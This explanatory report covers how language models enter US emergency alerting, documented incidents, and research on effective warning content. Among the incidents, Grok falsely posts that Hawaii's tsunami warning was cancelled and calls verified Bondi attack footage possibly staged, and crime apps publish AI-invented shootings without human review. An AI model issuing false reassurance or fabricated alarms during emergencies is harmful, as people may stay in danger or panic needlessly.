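# Misleading and Panic-Inducing Emergency Alerts from Language Models: How They Arise, What Harm They Do and What Prevents It

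## How does an emergency alert reach the public, and where do language models come in?

An emergency alert is a short message telling people in a given area about a present or imminent danger. It is official if it comes from a body with the authority to warn the public, such as a weather office, county emergency department or state agency in the United States. Until recently, a person wrote every alert or filled in a template written by someone else. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft warnings for officials, answer people who ask whether a storm is coming, write automatic notifications for phone apps and help hoaxers invent warnings. The path an alert takes determines where a model could introduce a mistake and who would catch it, so this account begins with an ordinary American tornado warning.

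### One tornado warning, from radar to phone

US forecasters have three levels of tornado alert. According to the National Weather Service, a tornado watch means that tornadoes are possible in a large area, often many counties or even several states, and it normally lasts four to eight hours. The Storm Prediction Center in Norman, Oklahoma, issues it, usually after conferring with local forecast offices. A tornado warning means that someone has seen a tornado or that radar has indicated one. The local forecast office issues it for an area about the size of a city or small county, and the advice changes from being prepared to going immediately to an interior room on the lowest floor. The highest level, a tornado emergency, is for a violent tornado already on the ground. A text that confuses "watch" and "warning" could send people to shelter hours too early or keep them from sheltering when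 a tornado is approaching.

The forecaster uses Doppler radar, satellite data and spotters' reports to decide whether to issue a warning. The National Weather Service explains that forecasters base warnings on the storm's expected track, not county lines. The office sends the warning as a computer file in the Common Alerting Protocol, an international format that lets one message feed many channels. A sample file from the National Weather Service, for two parishes in Louisiana, has coded fields for urgency, severity and certainty, a polygon of map coordinates, and the forecaster's description. It describes a large tornado near Midway, moving northeast at 40 miles an hour, and lists when it should reach each town. The texts for phones follow, and the main part of the shorter one reads, "TORNADO WARNING in this area til 8:28 AM CST. Take shelter now."

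The phone text leaves out Midway and the 40 miles an hour. The National Weather Service publishes a template for each hazard in advance, and only the expiry time changes from one tornado warning to the next. Every new tornado warning triggers a phone alert, according to *Mobile Alerting in the United States* (Gerber, 2023), a presentation from the service's dissemination office. Nobody composes weather alerts of this kind at the last minute, so a language model would have little to do. But a county that has to evacuate three streets or warn of a chemical leak writes its own text.

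Either way, the file goes next to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies may use it once FEMA has authorised them and they have bought approved software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). IPAWS authenticates the sender, checks that the file conforms to the format, and passes it on. It does not check whether the message is true or its wording makes sense. Gerber put the number of agencies with authority to send phone alerts at 1,600 in 2023. In 2020, federal auditors found that only 70% of the population lived under a local authority with access to IPAWS. Elsewhere, local officials must ask the state to send the alert, which causes delay. Japan's J-Alert is more centralised, with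 the national government sending warnings by satellite that automatically set off municipal loudspeakers.

On phones, the message appears as a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA). Cell towers broadcast it to every compatible phone in the area, and nobody has to sign up. Phones on 4G and later networks can show 360 characters, while phones on older networks can show only 90. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for carriers and broadcasters. Under its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), carriers must still transmit the 90-character version, though the commission proposes to retire it. The same rules require carriers to reach the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older equipment and for phones with location services switched off. Because of this precision, a template can say "this area" without naming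 the town.

Radio and television stations broadcast alerts through the Emergency Alert System and receive them in two ways. In the older one, each station monitors another and repeats what it picks up. This chain carries tones and speech but cannot carry text. Stations also collect alerts from IPAWS over the internet, and these can include up to 1,800 characters of on-screen text, according to an FCC handout. An audio recording can last at most two minutes. If the sender does not supply one, a machine reads the text aloud, and FEMA's *TIP 42* (2022) warns that it may pronounce 911 as "nine hundred and eleven".

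IPAWS also posts its public alerts to an internet feed, which companies may read after signing an agreement with FEMA.

### What a language model can know about the weather

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its makers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, it predicts one word or piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process. The text it starts from is called the prompt, which includes the user's question and any instructions and documents that a developer has supplied.

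Two common ways to adapt a general model to a particular job are fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand well-written warnings, to change how it words its output. With retrieval, a separate program looks up relevant documents at the time of each request and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems of both kinds. Some fetch current disaster alerts from official data services. Others apply fixed rules to a stream of incoming data to determine when a warning is needed, and use the model only to word the alert.

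Retrieval can give a model the current warning, which fine-tuning can't. A model's training usually ends months before anyone asks it a question, while a tornado warning may last half an hour, so neither the training text nor the fine-tuning examples can include this afternoon's warning. Unless something puts the live alert into the prompt, the model has no information on whether one is active. It will usually answer anyway, because it produces likely text, and the likely answer to a casual question about the weather is a mild one. The result can be false reassurance, which means stating or implying that there is no danger while an official alert is active. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed real alerts to test for this failure. Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps if the search runs and the page it finds is minutes old rather than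 hours old.

### Four routes from a model to the public

The most official way for a language model's text to reach the public is as a draft alert. An emergency manager types the facts into a chatbot or a specialised tool, asks for an alert of 360 characters, reads the result and sends it through IPAWS. That reading, by the manager or a colleague, is the only check on the text. FEMA's *IPAWS TIP #44*, a guidance note for alerting authorities, states that FEMA does not monitor, review, approve or disapprove the text of phone alerts, and that the content is the sole responsibility of whoever issues it. The note tells authorities to review the message before sending it and to write as much as possible in advance.

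The quality of alerts depends on the agencies that send them, which have to meet few requirements. Sutton (2025), a sociologist at the University at Albany who studies warning messages, described these requirements in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. One person in a jurisdiction must complete a two-hour online course, and one must demonstrate how to send a message in a training environment. Other staff with access don't have to do either. An agency doesn't need a written procedure, and its monthly proficiency test can be a message reading "Test, Test, Test".

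A chatbot's answer reaches the public with even fewer checks. Someone who hears thunder might ask an assistant whether to worry, and nobody else sees the answer first. The company behind the assistant can only act beforehand, by training the model, writing its instructions and choosing whether to connect it to live alerts. It can't know which of millions of conversations will take place under a tornado warning.

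Apps that write their own alerts work from the radio traffic of police and fire dispatchers. Software transcribes the audio, a model summarises the transcript, and the app sends the summary to phones nearby. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* cites three sources who said the crime-awareness app Citizen published such alerts before anyone had read them. CrimeRadar, a similar service, reviews errors as they come to light, according to the Athol Daily News, which means after publication. These messages never pass through IPAWS, so there is no authorised sender to authenticate. They can still look official enough to frighten people. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) covers, among other cases, an app that reported a fire brigade's training exercise as a real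 fire.

A fabricated alert is a false warning that someone has deliberately made to look real. Only the person who wants it to deceive checks the text beforehand, and a language model saves that person time and tidies the prose. Most of the checking comes afterwards, from officials, journalists and platform users. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) notes that corrections often arrive after a post has peaked. Fabricators mostly have to use social media and ordinary messages, because IPAWS authenticates its senders. Broadcasting is more vulnerable. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) recalled that more than a decade earlier, viewers in several states saw what looked like a real alert announcing that the dead were rising from their graves. That hijacking didn't require a language model.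 In June 2026 the FCC ordered broadcasters to tighten their security against hijacking and proposed that stations authenticate every alert before transmitting it.

### Why officials want help with the wording

Most emergency managers are not writers, and they have to write alerts during a crisis. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin describe staff trying to get one warning out across a dozen platforms, each with its own length limit and formatting rules. They give a sample alert from an exercise in a fictional Missouri county, where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. The alert puts the leak at "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor" and orders everyone in the "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols", without expanding any of the abbreviations. SIP stands for shelter in place, which means go indoors and stay there. At about 370 characters, the alert is also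 too long for even the longer phone format.

Language models appeal mostly because they are good at cutting text to length and replacing jargon with plain words. They could also prompt the writer for missing information. Sutton testified that fewer than one in ten of the phone alerts sent between 2012 and 2022 were complete, meaning that they gave the source, hazard, location, time and protective action (what people should do to reduce their danger). Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that these two faults, jargon and missing information, are why public communication attracts so much interest from government employees and start-ups. Staff shortages add to the interest, as does price, because a general-purpose chatbot costs little or nothing. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a profession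 with pervasive staffing problems and shrinking funds, for which commercial products are often far too expensive.

This help may not require a language model. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* page offers a tool called the Message Design Dashboard. An official enters the facts of the emergency, and the tool drafts alerts of 90 and 360 characters. Sutton, who co-designed it, says it supplies contents and a systematic workflow. Ordinary software can do both. Sutton's team trained more than 500 emergency managers to use the tool before the contract ended in May 2025.

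### How much they already use it

Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts in the field think its use is probably already pervasive in state and local departments. One of them, Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, had just heard of a county manager whose hurricane graphic, made with a chatbot, was wrong. The experts may well be right, but this evidence is opinion and an anecdote, and the surveys address the question only indirectly.

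NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey*, from the state's association of counties, found that 188 of 299 county employees (63%) used at least one generative tool in the winter of 2025–26. Respondents came from 67 departments, so the figure describes county government in general and not the people who send alerts. PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026) surveyed a more relevant group, 1,975 people in policing, corrections, emergency communications, and fire and ambulance services. Of these, 22.8% said they had used AI to support operations, and half of the agencies using it had no formal policy. PowerDMS sells policy software to such agencies, which is a reason for some caution about the second figure. "AI to support operations" could also cover many tasks other than writing warnings.

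Other evidence suggests slower adoption. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study that draws on workshops with American emergency managers, found that most were still cautious and worried about accuracy and overreliance. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, the research organisation RAND counted 1,179 AI products of possible use to the field, but only about half were intended for emergency management or had any documented use in it. StateScoop, reporting on studies by RAND and two other non-profits, identified governance, procurement and skills as the main obstacles. These findings are compatible with widespread informal use. While an agency spends two years buying an approved tool, its staff may be pasting drafts into a free chatbot, and a ban gives them a reason not to mention it.

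Any estimate of how many official alerts began as a model's draft would be unreliable for now, because none of these surveys counts them. The alerts themselves don't show it either. The sample tornado file has fields for the sender, the hazard, the area and the expiry time, but none for who or what wrote the text.

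## What has gone wrong outside the laboratory so far?

Official alerts carry no record of who drafted them, so the known mistakes come mainly from sources where outsiders can tell that AI was involved: chatbots that answer in public, crime apps that label their summaries as AI-generated, and a few graphics made by officials. The documented cases are mostly American and run from mid-2025 to autumn 2026. They are anecdotes that reporters and police departments happened to publish, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

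### Chatbots that denied a danger

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast on 29 July 2025, authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, posted that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. because data "showed no significant waves", and added, "Hawaii is safe." *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a report by the news site SFGATE carried in The Star, shows that the centre issued the warning at 2:43 p.m. and kept it active until after 10:30 p.m., when it downgraded it to an advisory. The waves did not reach Hawaii until the evening, so none could have been measured there at 3:23 p.m.

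Grok replies publicly to X users who tag it, but there is no count of how many people read these replies. Other users corrected them by posting screenshots and complaining. Grok answered one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but a chatbot can't ensure that itself. X did not respond to SFGATE's request for comment. The tsunami did no major damage, and no one is known to have stayed near the shore because of Grok.

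Grok's answers were also inconsistent. Four minutes after the false claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Anyone who tested the chatbot with only that second question would have concluded that it was working.

People also complained that evening about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that often appear above search results. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so it is hard to know how many ordinary searchers saw a similar one. Google's spokesperson pointed to a dedicated alert feature that search now displayed for the topic. Meanwhile, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI-generated videos of enormous waves were collecting millions of views. A worried Honolulu resident could have found fake footage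 of a catastrophe and a false all-clear within a few minutes.

Grok made a related mistake about a real attack, the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, when users asked it whether videos from the scene were genuine. According to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an AFP report, Grok described verified footage of a bystander confronting an attacker as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested that it "may be staged". It attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone earlier in the year, and withdrew that claim only after a user pressed it to look again. Fact-checkers corrected the other errors. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* cites a German fact-check which found that Grok had initially dismissed the viral video as false. There are no known cases of the errors putting anyone in danger. Users were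 asking about evidence, not whether to flee, so Grok denied a danger only in a loose sense, but this is the closest case from an actual attack.

### Apps that invented one

In July 2026 users of a crime app in Waco, Texas, received an alert that an officer had been injured in a shooting. There had been no shooting. The police were holding a training exercise on a secondary radio channel, and the app combined that traffic with the main channel, as the department's spokesperson, Cierra Shipley, explained in KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*. The department corrected the story publicly and asked residents to verify such alerts with it or with local news, though it did not tell them to stop using the apps. KXXV, a local television station, reports no injury or disruption. (Its own web article carries a note that AI helped convert it from the broadcast, with editors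 checking the result, which is the step the app left out.)

KXXV does not name the app, so its exact software is unknown. Judging by Shipley's description, it probably transcribes and summarises scanner audio, as similar apps do. One such app, CrimeRadar, uses speech-to-text software and generative AI, according to the Athol Daily News.

An app also reported a fire district's exercise in Frederick, Colorado, as a real fire. On 30 January 2026 it notified some residents that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. The district posted a correction and urged people to check several sources before acting. It also plans to use a channel that does not air publicly, the Fire and Safety Journal Americas reports. That should work, but it requires the district to change its habits, and the public will lose access to some accurate radio traffic as well as the exercises.

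CrimeRadar accounts for many of the other cases. On 9 December 2025 it alerted users that someone had shot a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 that morning, according to ABC17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report*. No such shooting happened in Columbia. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) reports that the alert drew on dispatches from three other counties, one of them in the Kansas City area, and on a "Genevieve County" that does not exist (Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County). In a news release that night, the police chief, Jill Schlude, wrote about unnecessary fear and confusion from such apps, but there is no estimate of how many people saw this alert or what they did.

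On 27 April 2026 James Sullivan, the police chief of Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a cruiser to check whether a particular person was at the town hall. CrimeRadar's summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall", and somebody posted it on social media. A dispatcher in neighbouring Athol noticed it, and Athol's police chief phoned Sullivan, who confirmed that nothing was happening. The Athol Daily News reports that, according to the company, the report had not met its criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents and neither users nor police had flagged it. The report disappeared from the app because only the past two weeks are shown. The known harm is one unnecessary phone call between police departments and some alarm on Facebook, the extent of which is unknown.

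The best-known of these transcription errors comes from Bend, Oregon. An officer was at "Shop with a Cop", a holiday event at which police take children to buy toys, but the app reported the officer "shot with a cop". In Futurism's *Radio Slop*, Sheila Miller of the Bend police calls this especially frightening for officers' families. The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025) reports that the company admitted "serious transcription issues" and apologised in a statement to the BBC. 404 Media found that Citizen made a similar error, turning a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident".

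Better speech recognition would not prevent every false alert. In Boulder, Colorado, CrimeRadar reported that a firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency on a day when no Boulder firefighter was hurt. Jamie Barker of the city's fire department thought the app had got the audio wrong, summarised it wrongly and added an assumption. Another false alert in Boulder involved no radio. In the autumn of 2025, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, which uses an AI service called Samdesk, sent out an alert of an active shooter at a federal facility. Police spokesperson Dionne Waugh said the AI had taken the information from an old online post. Residents made multiple calls to Boulder's dispatchers. Nextdoor has since added verification steps for mass shootings and wildfires, and lets local agencies flag errors on a map. It also removes posts that prove wrong, but Waugh pointed out that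 people can't learn from a removal whether the reported event happened.

A case closer to an institution's own warning channel occurred in April 2026, when parents at an elementary school in Mt. Vernon, Missouri, received an automated message about a school shooter who did not exist. The county sheriff's office issued a message about it on 16 April. Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* describes the reaction as panic, a word that disaster researchers use more strictly. The "AI system" could be a language model or detection software that triggers a prewritten message, so the case belongs in this group only provisionally. WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) describes alerts in a Pennsylvania town for crimes that police say never occurred. This case is also provisional, because it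 is not clear that AI wrote the alerts.

None of this establishes an error rate. CrimeRadar reportedly had more than two million users by December 2025 and covers all 50 states, but nobody outside the company knows how many of its alerts are right, though some are. On 30 July 2026 it reported a disturbance at a convenience store in Greenfield, Massachusetts, and the police chief confirmed most of the details. The app gave the time as 6:32 p.m., but the emergency call had come at 9:32, exactly three hours later, which is the difference between Pacific and Eastern time. Users can check alerts to some extent by playing the original radio audio, which the app's publisher, TownTalk, makes available, but this may be harder for people who are frightened.

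### Wrong details from official sources

The US National Weather Service has published at least one map with invented towns. On a Saturday in January 2026 (3 January, according to the AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* page), its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The forecast gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed the larger gusts missing "Whata Bod", to the south. The agency confirmed to the Washington Post that the office had used AI to create the base map for the forecast (Mellen, *‘Whata Bod’*, republished in the Spokesman-Review).

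The map was posted publicly on social media. The service's spokesperson said that the office "quickly corrected" it, but the post stayed up until Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. No harm is known, and the weather was mild. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that the service would use generative AI for a dangerous event. The service told the newspaper that it does not commonly use AI for public material but does not prohibit it. A graphic from its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, on 25 November had also contained misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini model, though the service did not confirm that AI had made it.

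In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might strike the coast with a "sting jet" of high winds. The manager published it to focus local "stakeholders" on the county's risk. A meteorologist spotted the graphic and called Laura Myers, who told Bittle that it "was not meteorologically accurate". The term "sting jet" may have been the mistake, since meteorologists associate these narrow streams of descending wind with certain mid-latitude storms, not with typical hurricanes. There is no record of a public correction.

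The Associated Press's *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) describes the storm's damage, and nothing links any of it to the graphic. The evidence for this case is thin given the attention it has received. Bittle heard it from Myers, who heard it from the meteorologist, and neither the county nor the chatbot is named in the story. But it is the only case in which an official apparently used a chatbot to warn people about a storm that went on to kill someone. It also matters that the manager was trying to get people to take a real danger seriously, and Myers thought the chatbot had done what the manager wanted.

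In May 2025, California's fire agency, Cal Fire, launched a chatbot to give the public near-real-time emergency information. CalMatters (2025) tested it and found that it could not accurately describe a given fire's containment or tell users about evacuation orders. The R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk* reports that the chatbot's information on the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was almost a week old. Asked about evacuations, the chatbot often replied "I'm not sure". That is much better than a confident "no", but a resident who can smell smoke still loses time by asking. Reporters found these faults by testing, and there are no reports that the answers misled a resident.

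### Which routes produced which errors

Sorting the cases by how the text reached people, and by what was wrong with it, gives a fairly clean pattern.

| Route | Invented danger | Denied danger | Wrong or outdated detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material published by officials | None known | None known | Idaho map; Isaias graphic |
| Chatbot answers | None known | Hawaii tsunami; Bondi Beach | Cal Fire |
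| Apps and automatic messages | Waco; Frederick; Columbia; Orange; Bend; Boulder (two); Mt. Vernon | None known | Greenfield |

The Isaias graphic could go in the first column instead, since the hurricane was real but the sting jet perhaps was not.

Part of the pattern comes from how people use each product. A crime app sends a message only when its software finds an incident, so its visible errors are almost certain to be invented incidents. If it misses a real shooting, it sends nothing, and no police department issues a press release about the missing alert. People ask a chatbot about a tsunami because they have already heard of one, so the chatbot can wrongly tell them there is no danger. The pattern doesn't show that chatbots are generally too calm or that the apps never miss anything, because the empty cells may represent errors that nobody was in a position to notice.

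No false text written by a language model is publicly known to have gone out through Wireless Emergency Alerts or another country's official phone alert system. False phone alerts also happen without language models, as when Los Angeles County sent one by mistake during the wildfires of January 2025. In a preliminary assessment, the county attributed the copies that kept arriving afterwards to telecommunications faults. Hoaxers have used Facebook, as with the invented bushfire evacuations described in AAP's *Fake fire, evacuation alerts target users in Australia, NZ*. The absence of a known case is mildly encouraging, but if an official pasted a chatbot's mistake into an alert, the public would probably put it down to human error.

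### Recorded harm and feared harm

None of these errors is known to have killed or injured anyone. The recorded effects are the calls to Boulder's dispatchers, the call from Athol to Orange, frightened parents in Mt. Vernon, and the time police and fire staff spent writing corrections. These effects have been described but not measured. Waugh, for example, spoke of "multiple" calls without giving a number.

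The larger harms are so far only predictions. Cindy Hunter, who supervises dispatchers in Greenfield, warned that residents phoning to check an app's report could tie up staff who should be answering emergencies. This is plausible, but Greenfield's police chief said the department had not had trouble with such calls. Gloninger feared that invented towns would damage trust in the weather service, but no one has measured whether they did.

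Harm from false reassurance would be harder to find than harm from a false alarm. A false report of a shooter makes people phone the police, who then know that something has gone wrong, but someone who goes back to the beach after reading a false claim that a tsunami warning is over has no reason to phone anyone.

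## What must a warning say for people to act on it in time?

A badly worded alert can do harm even when every fact in it is right, because people rarely act as soon as their phones sound. They first try to find out whether the warning is real, whether it applies to them and what they should do, and in a tornado this can use up most of the time they have. Most researchers who study warnings think the message itself should answer these questions. There is fairly good evidence that such messages are clearer and easier to believe, but weaker evidence that they make people take shelter sooner.

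### The steps between hearing and acting

The usual account of the steps between warning and action comes from Mileti and Sorensen (1990), who reviewed more than 200 studies for FEMA in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*. Later researchers call it the Warning Response Model. If a tornado alert is sent to a family at home, someone first has to receive it, which won't happen if the phones are switched off. They have to understand it as the sender intended, and they have to believe it. Then they have to personalise it, the researchers' word for concluding that the danger applies to them and not just to people elsewhere in the county. After that they decide what to do, and do it.

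Each step makes the next more likely, so an early mistake affects the later steps. Sutton testified that some jurisdictions use "evacuation warning" for "prepare to leave" and "evacuation order" for "leave now", and that a significant portion of the people her team studied could not tell which term meant which action. Someone who takes "order" to mean "get ready" may believe the alert, know that it applies to their street, and still stay home to pack.

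The sequence has exceptions. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates to skip school and party in another town, and an older woman who goes only because her daughter insists. Other people complete every step except the last, because they have no car, which better wording can't fix, or because they won't leave until they know a relative is safe. Mileti and Sorensen assembled their model of the sequence from existing findings, knew of no study that had measured all its parts together, and said it needed future tests.

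### Where the time goes

Checking goes on throughout this process. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third, is to look for confirmation. They want to hear the message again, learn more and talk it over. Researchers call this milling. In the family's case, one person looks out of the window, another turns on the television and a third phones a grandmother. (Many emergency managers have worried about the opposite reaction, panic, which is a separate question.)

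The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) uses the term "protective action initiation time" for the time people take to start protecting themselves. It includes milling (checking the warning with others), finding family members and getting ready. The National Academies put the best lead time for a tornado warning at between 15 minutes and just over 30. With too much more time than that, people are less likely to follow the advice promptly. If a family has 15 minutes and spends ten of them checking the warning, it has five left to gather everyone and get downstairs.

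Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, helps people understand and believe a real warning, and it would have spared people in Waco a scare when a crime app falsely reported that a police officer had been shot. The aim is to make checking quick. In the studies that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed, people checked less if the original warning was specific, if they had already received several warnings, or if they were familiar with the hazard. They checked more when they had more time.

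Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, examined whether a phone message alone could shorten the delay. They varied how much information the messages contained, and longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. Government Technology's *Longer Messages Are Needed for Wireless Emergency Alerts* describes a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that reached much the same conclusion about 90-character alerts, partly from focus groups, interviews and surveys after real incidents. Largely the same researchers did both studies, so together they are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings. The 2017 study also measured people's inclination to search rather than the delay itself, although it is reasonable to expect one to lead to the other.

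### The five elements

PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives international readers the same five elements of a complete message, from source to protective action, that are used in the United States. The reasoning behind the list follows from milling, since people have to look up whatever a message leaves out.

If a warning doesn't name its source, people have to find out whether it is genuine. Mileti and Sorensen thought the most believable source was a mixed group, such as the mayor, local scientists and the Red Cross speaking together. A list like that doesn't fit in a phone alert, and current advice is to name one familiar organisation, spelled out in full. The warning should also name the hazard and describe its consequences, because people who don't know what a "hazardous materials release" does to them have to find out before they can take it seriously.

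If a warning doesn't give the location, people have to check a map, or they assume the danger is somewhere else. Mileti and Sorensen recommended naming the streets that bound a flood and, if people outside that area might be frightened, telling them that they are safe and why. A warning should also say when the danger will arrive and when people should have finished protecting themselves, because without those times a reader may reasonably delay acting.

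Instructions for protective action are the part of a warning that officials are most likely to think they have covered when they haven't. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of "get to high ground". People can disagree about what counts as high ground, so they suggested something like "ground higher than the top of City Hall". Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021) point out that specific guidance makes people more confident that they can protect themselves, but that it is often missing from automated warnings on channels with short messages, such as Twitter.

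### What ten years of phone alerts contained

Sutton's figure of fewer than one complete phone alert in ten comes from *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023), which coded 6,080 alerts sent up to April 2022 and found that 8.5% were complete. The researchers left out National Weather Service alerts, including the standard tornado warning, as well as missing-person alerts, tests, cancellations, updates and messages in Spanish. The figure therefore describes what counties, cities and states wrote about events such as fires, chemical leaks and police incidents. About 69% of the messages were the 90-character kind.

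Olson broke the results down by element in a presentation for FEMA:

| Element | What readers look up if it is missing | Share of 90-character alerts with it | Share of 360-character alerts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Is this real? | 26.6% | 52.1% |
| Hazard | What is happening? | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| Location | Am I in the area? | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Time | How long do I have? | 32.8% | 53.5% |
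| Protective action | What should I do? | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| All five | | 2.9% | 21.1% |

Missing sources and times account for most of the failures. Only 34.5% of the alerts named a source, so about two-thirds would have been incomplete even if every other element had been perfect. Length matters a good deal, but four in five of the longer alerts were also incomplete, even though 360 characters is usually enough to include the name of the county.

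The figure of 8.5% complete makes the alerts sound a little worse than they are, because an alert that lacks only its source counts as incomplete, just like one that reads "Emergency, evacuate". The count also shows only whether an element is present, and Olson found that just 21.9% of the alerts described the hazard in addition to naming it. The study didn't measure what recipients did, so it can't show how many people lost time.

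Olson coded "in your area" the same as giving no location at all. The "this area" in the National Weather Service's template is easier to defend because carriers can now target alerts precisely, but readers who don't know that will look up a map.

Wildfire alerts had similar gaps. In *Ember Alerts*, Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues (2023) coded the contents of 1,284 alerts issued from January 2020 to April 2022. The alerts included the location, guidance and name of the hazard more often than the source, consequences or timing. Acronyms were common in both short and long alerts, and the wording used to tell people to evacuate varied between states and even within them.

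### Which words make a warning more urgent

An alert can contain all five elements and still not sound urgent. Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, used an expert panel to turn the research into advice for officials on content and style, with model messages for phone alerts and Twitter. They recommend using familiar words and landmarks and avoiding jargon and abbreviations. Commands ("leave", "stay"), selective capitals and the word "now" draw attention and increase the sense of urgency.

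*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) cites research by Potter and colleagues in support of naming a hazard's likely impacts and depicting its severity and certainty accurately, which makes people see more risk and apply the warning to themselves. Accuracy matters because capitals and talk of death will probably make a message feel urgent whether or not the danger justifies it, which is one reason to worry about a language model that uses them freely.

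The order of the elements also affects what people understand, believe and decide. For a 360-character alert, the *Warning Lexicon* recommends source, hazard, location, guidance and time, in that order. In messages of 90 to 280 characters, time goes before guidance. The elements often overlap. For example, "leave now" is both guidance and time.

Officials often don't know enough to be specific. Mileti and Sorensen advised them to admit what they don't know and still give a firm instruction. In their example, officials say they can't tell whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper, but recommend that everyone leave anyway. They also warned that if a message makes a small mistake, such as calling Broad Street "Board Street", residents can work out what it means but may wonder what else is wrong. By that standard, the invented Idaho towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod" would have been a serious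 problem in a real emergency.

### The Warning Lexicon and its test

This is a lot to remember during an emergency. The Warning Lexicon is a collection of ready-made English statements that officials can combine into an alert. For each of 48 hazards, it gives the likely impacts and suitable protective actions, with blanks for the source, place and time. The Message Design Dashboard, the official software described earlier, includes all 48 hazards.

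Sutton, Olson and Waugh broke 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas into their parts and merged the duplicates, ending up with 112 protective actions and 93 impact statements. Few of the templates described impacts, so the team wrote those statements from the websites of FEMA and other agencies. Fifteen hazard specialists then checked the facts, and five communication specialists checked the language. "Stay away from sick people" was cut because it could stigmatise some groups and because it is hard to tell in public who is sick.

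The Lexicon contains no maps or pictures and no guidance for officials on when to send an alert. It also has no reading-level score, because the usual formulas need a few hundred words of text to work properly.

Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested the Lexicon on 973 people from New York City. They assigned each person to one of five hazards: a blackout, a police incident, an infectious disease, heavy snow or a chemical release. Each person received either an incomplete message of the kind agencies now send, a complete message in the same everyday style, or a message from the Lexicon. This made 15 groups, of about 65 people each if the split was even.

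The Lexicon version did better than the other two on understanding, belief and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can do what they need to do). The three versions did not differ on five other outcomes: personalising the threat, being able to decide, believing that the recommended action would work, and two measures of information seeking (Sutton, 2025, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*). Sutton's presentation ranks the versions but gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the Lexicon version's gains were large or barely detectable.

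The results on information seeking fit the theory least well. Information seeking is the test's closest measure of milling, and the complete messages did not reduce it, although Wood and colleagues had found that longer messages did. Length may explain some of the difference. In the police example that Sutton shows, the incomplete message has about 190 characters and the Lexicon message about 220, so neither is very short. The Lexicon message also tells people to check the city's website for updates, which directs them to look for more information.

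The police messages also give different advice. The incomplete one tells people to stay inside, lock their doors and not answer if someone knocks. The Lexicon one warns of traffic delays and tells people to avoid a street corner. These sound like two different emergencies, so in this example at least, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from completeness and how much from the change of advice.

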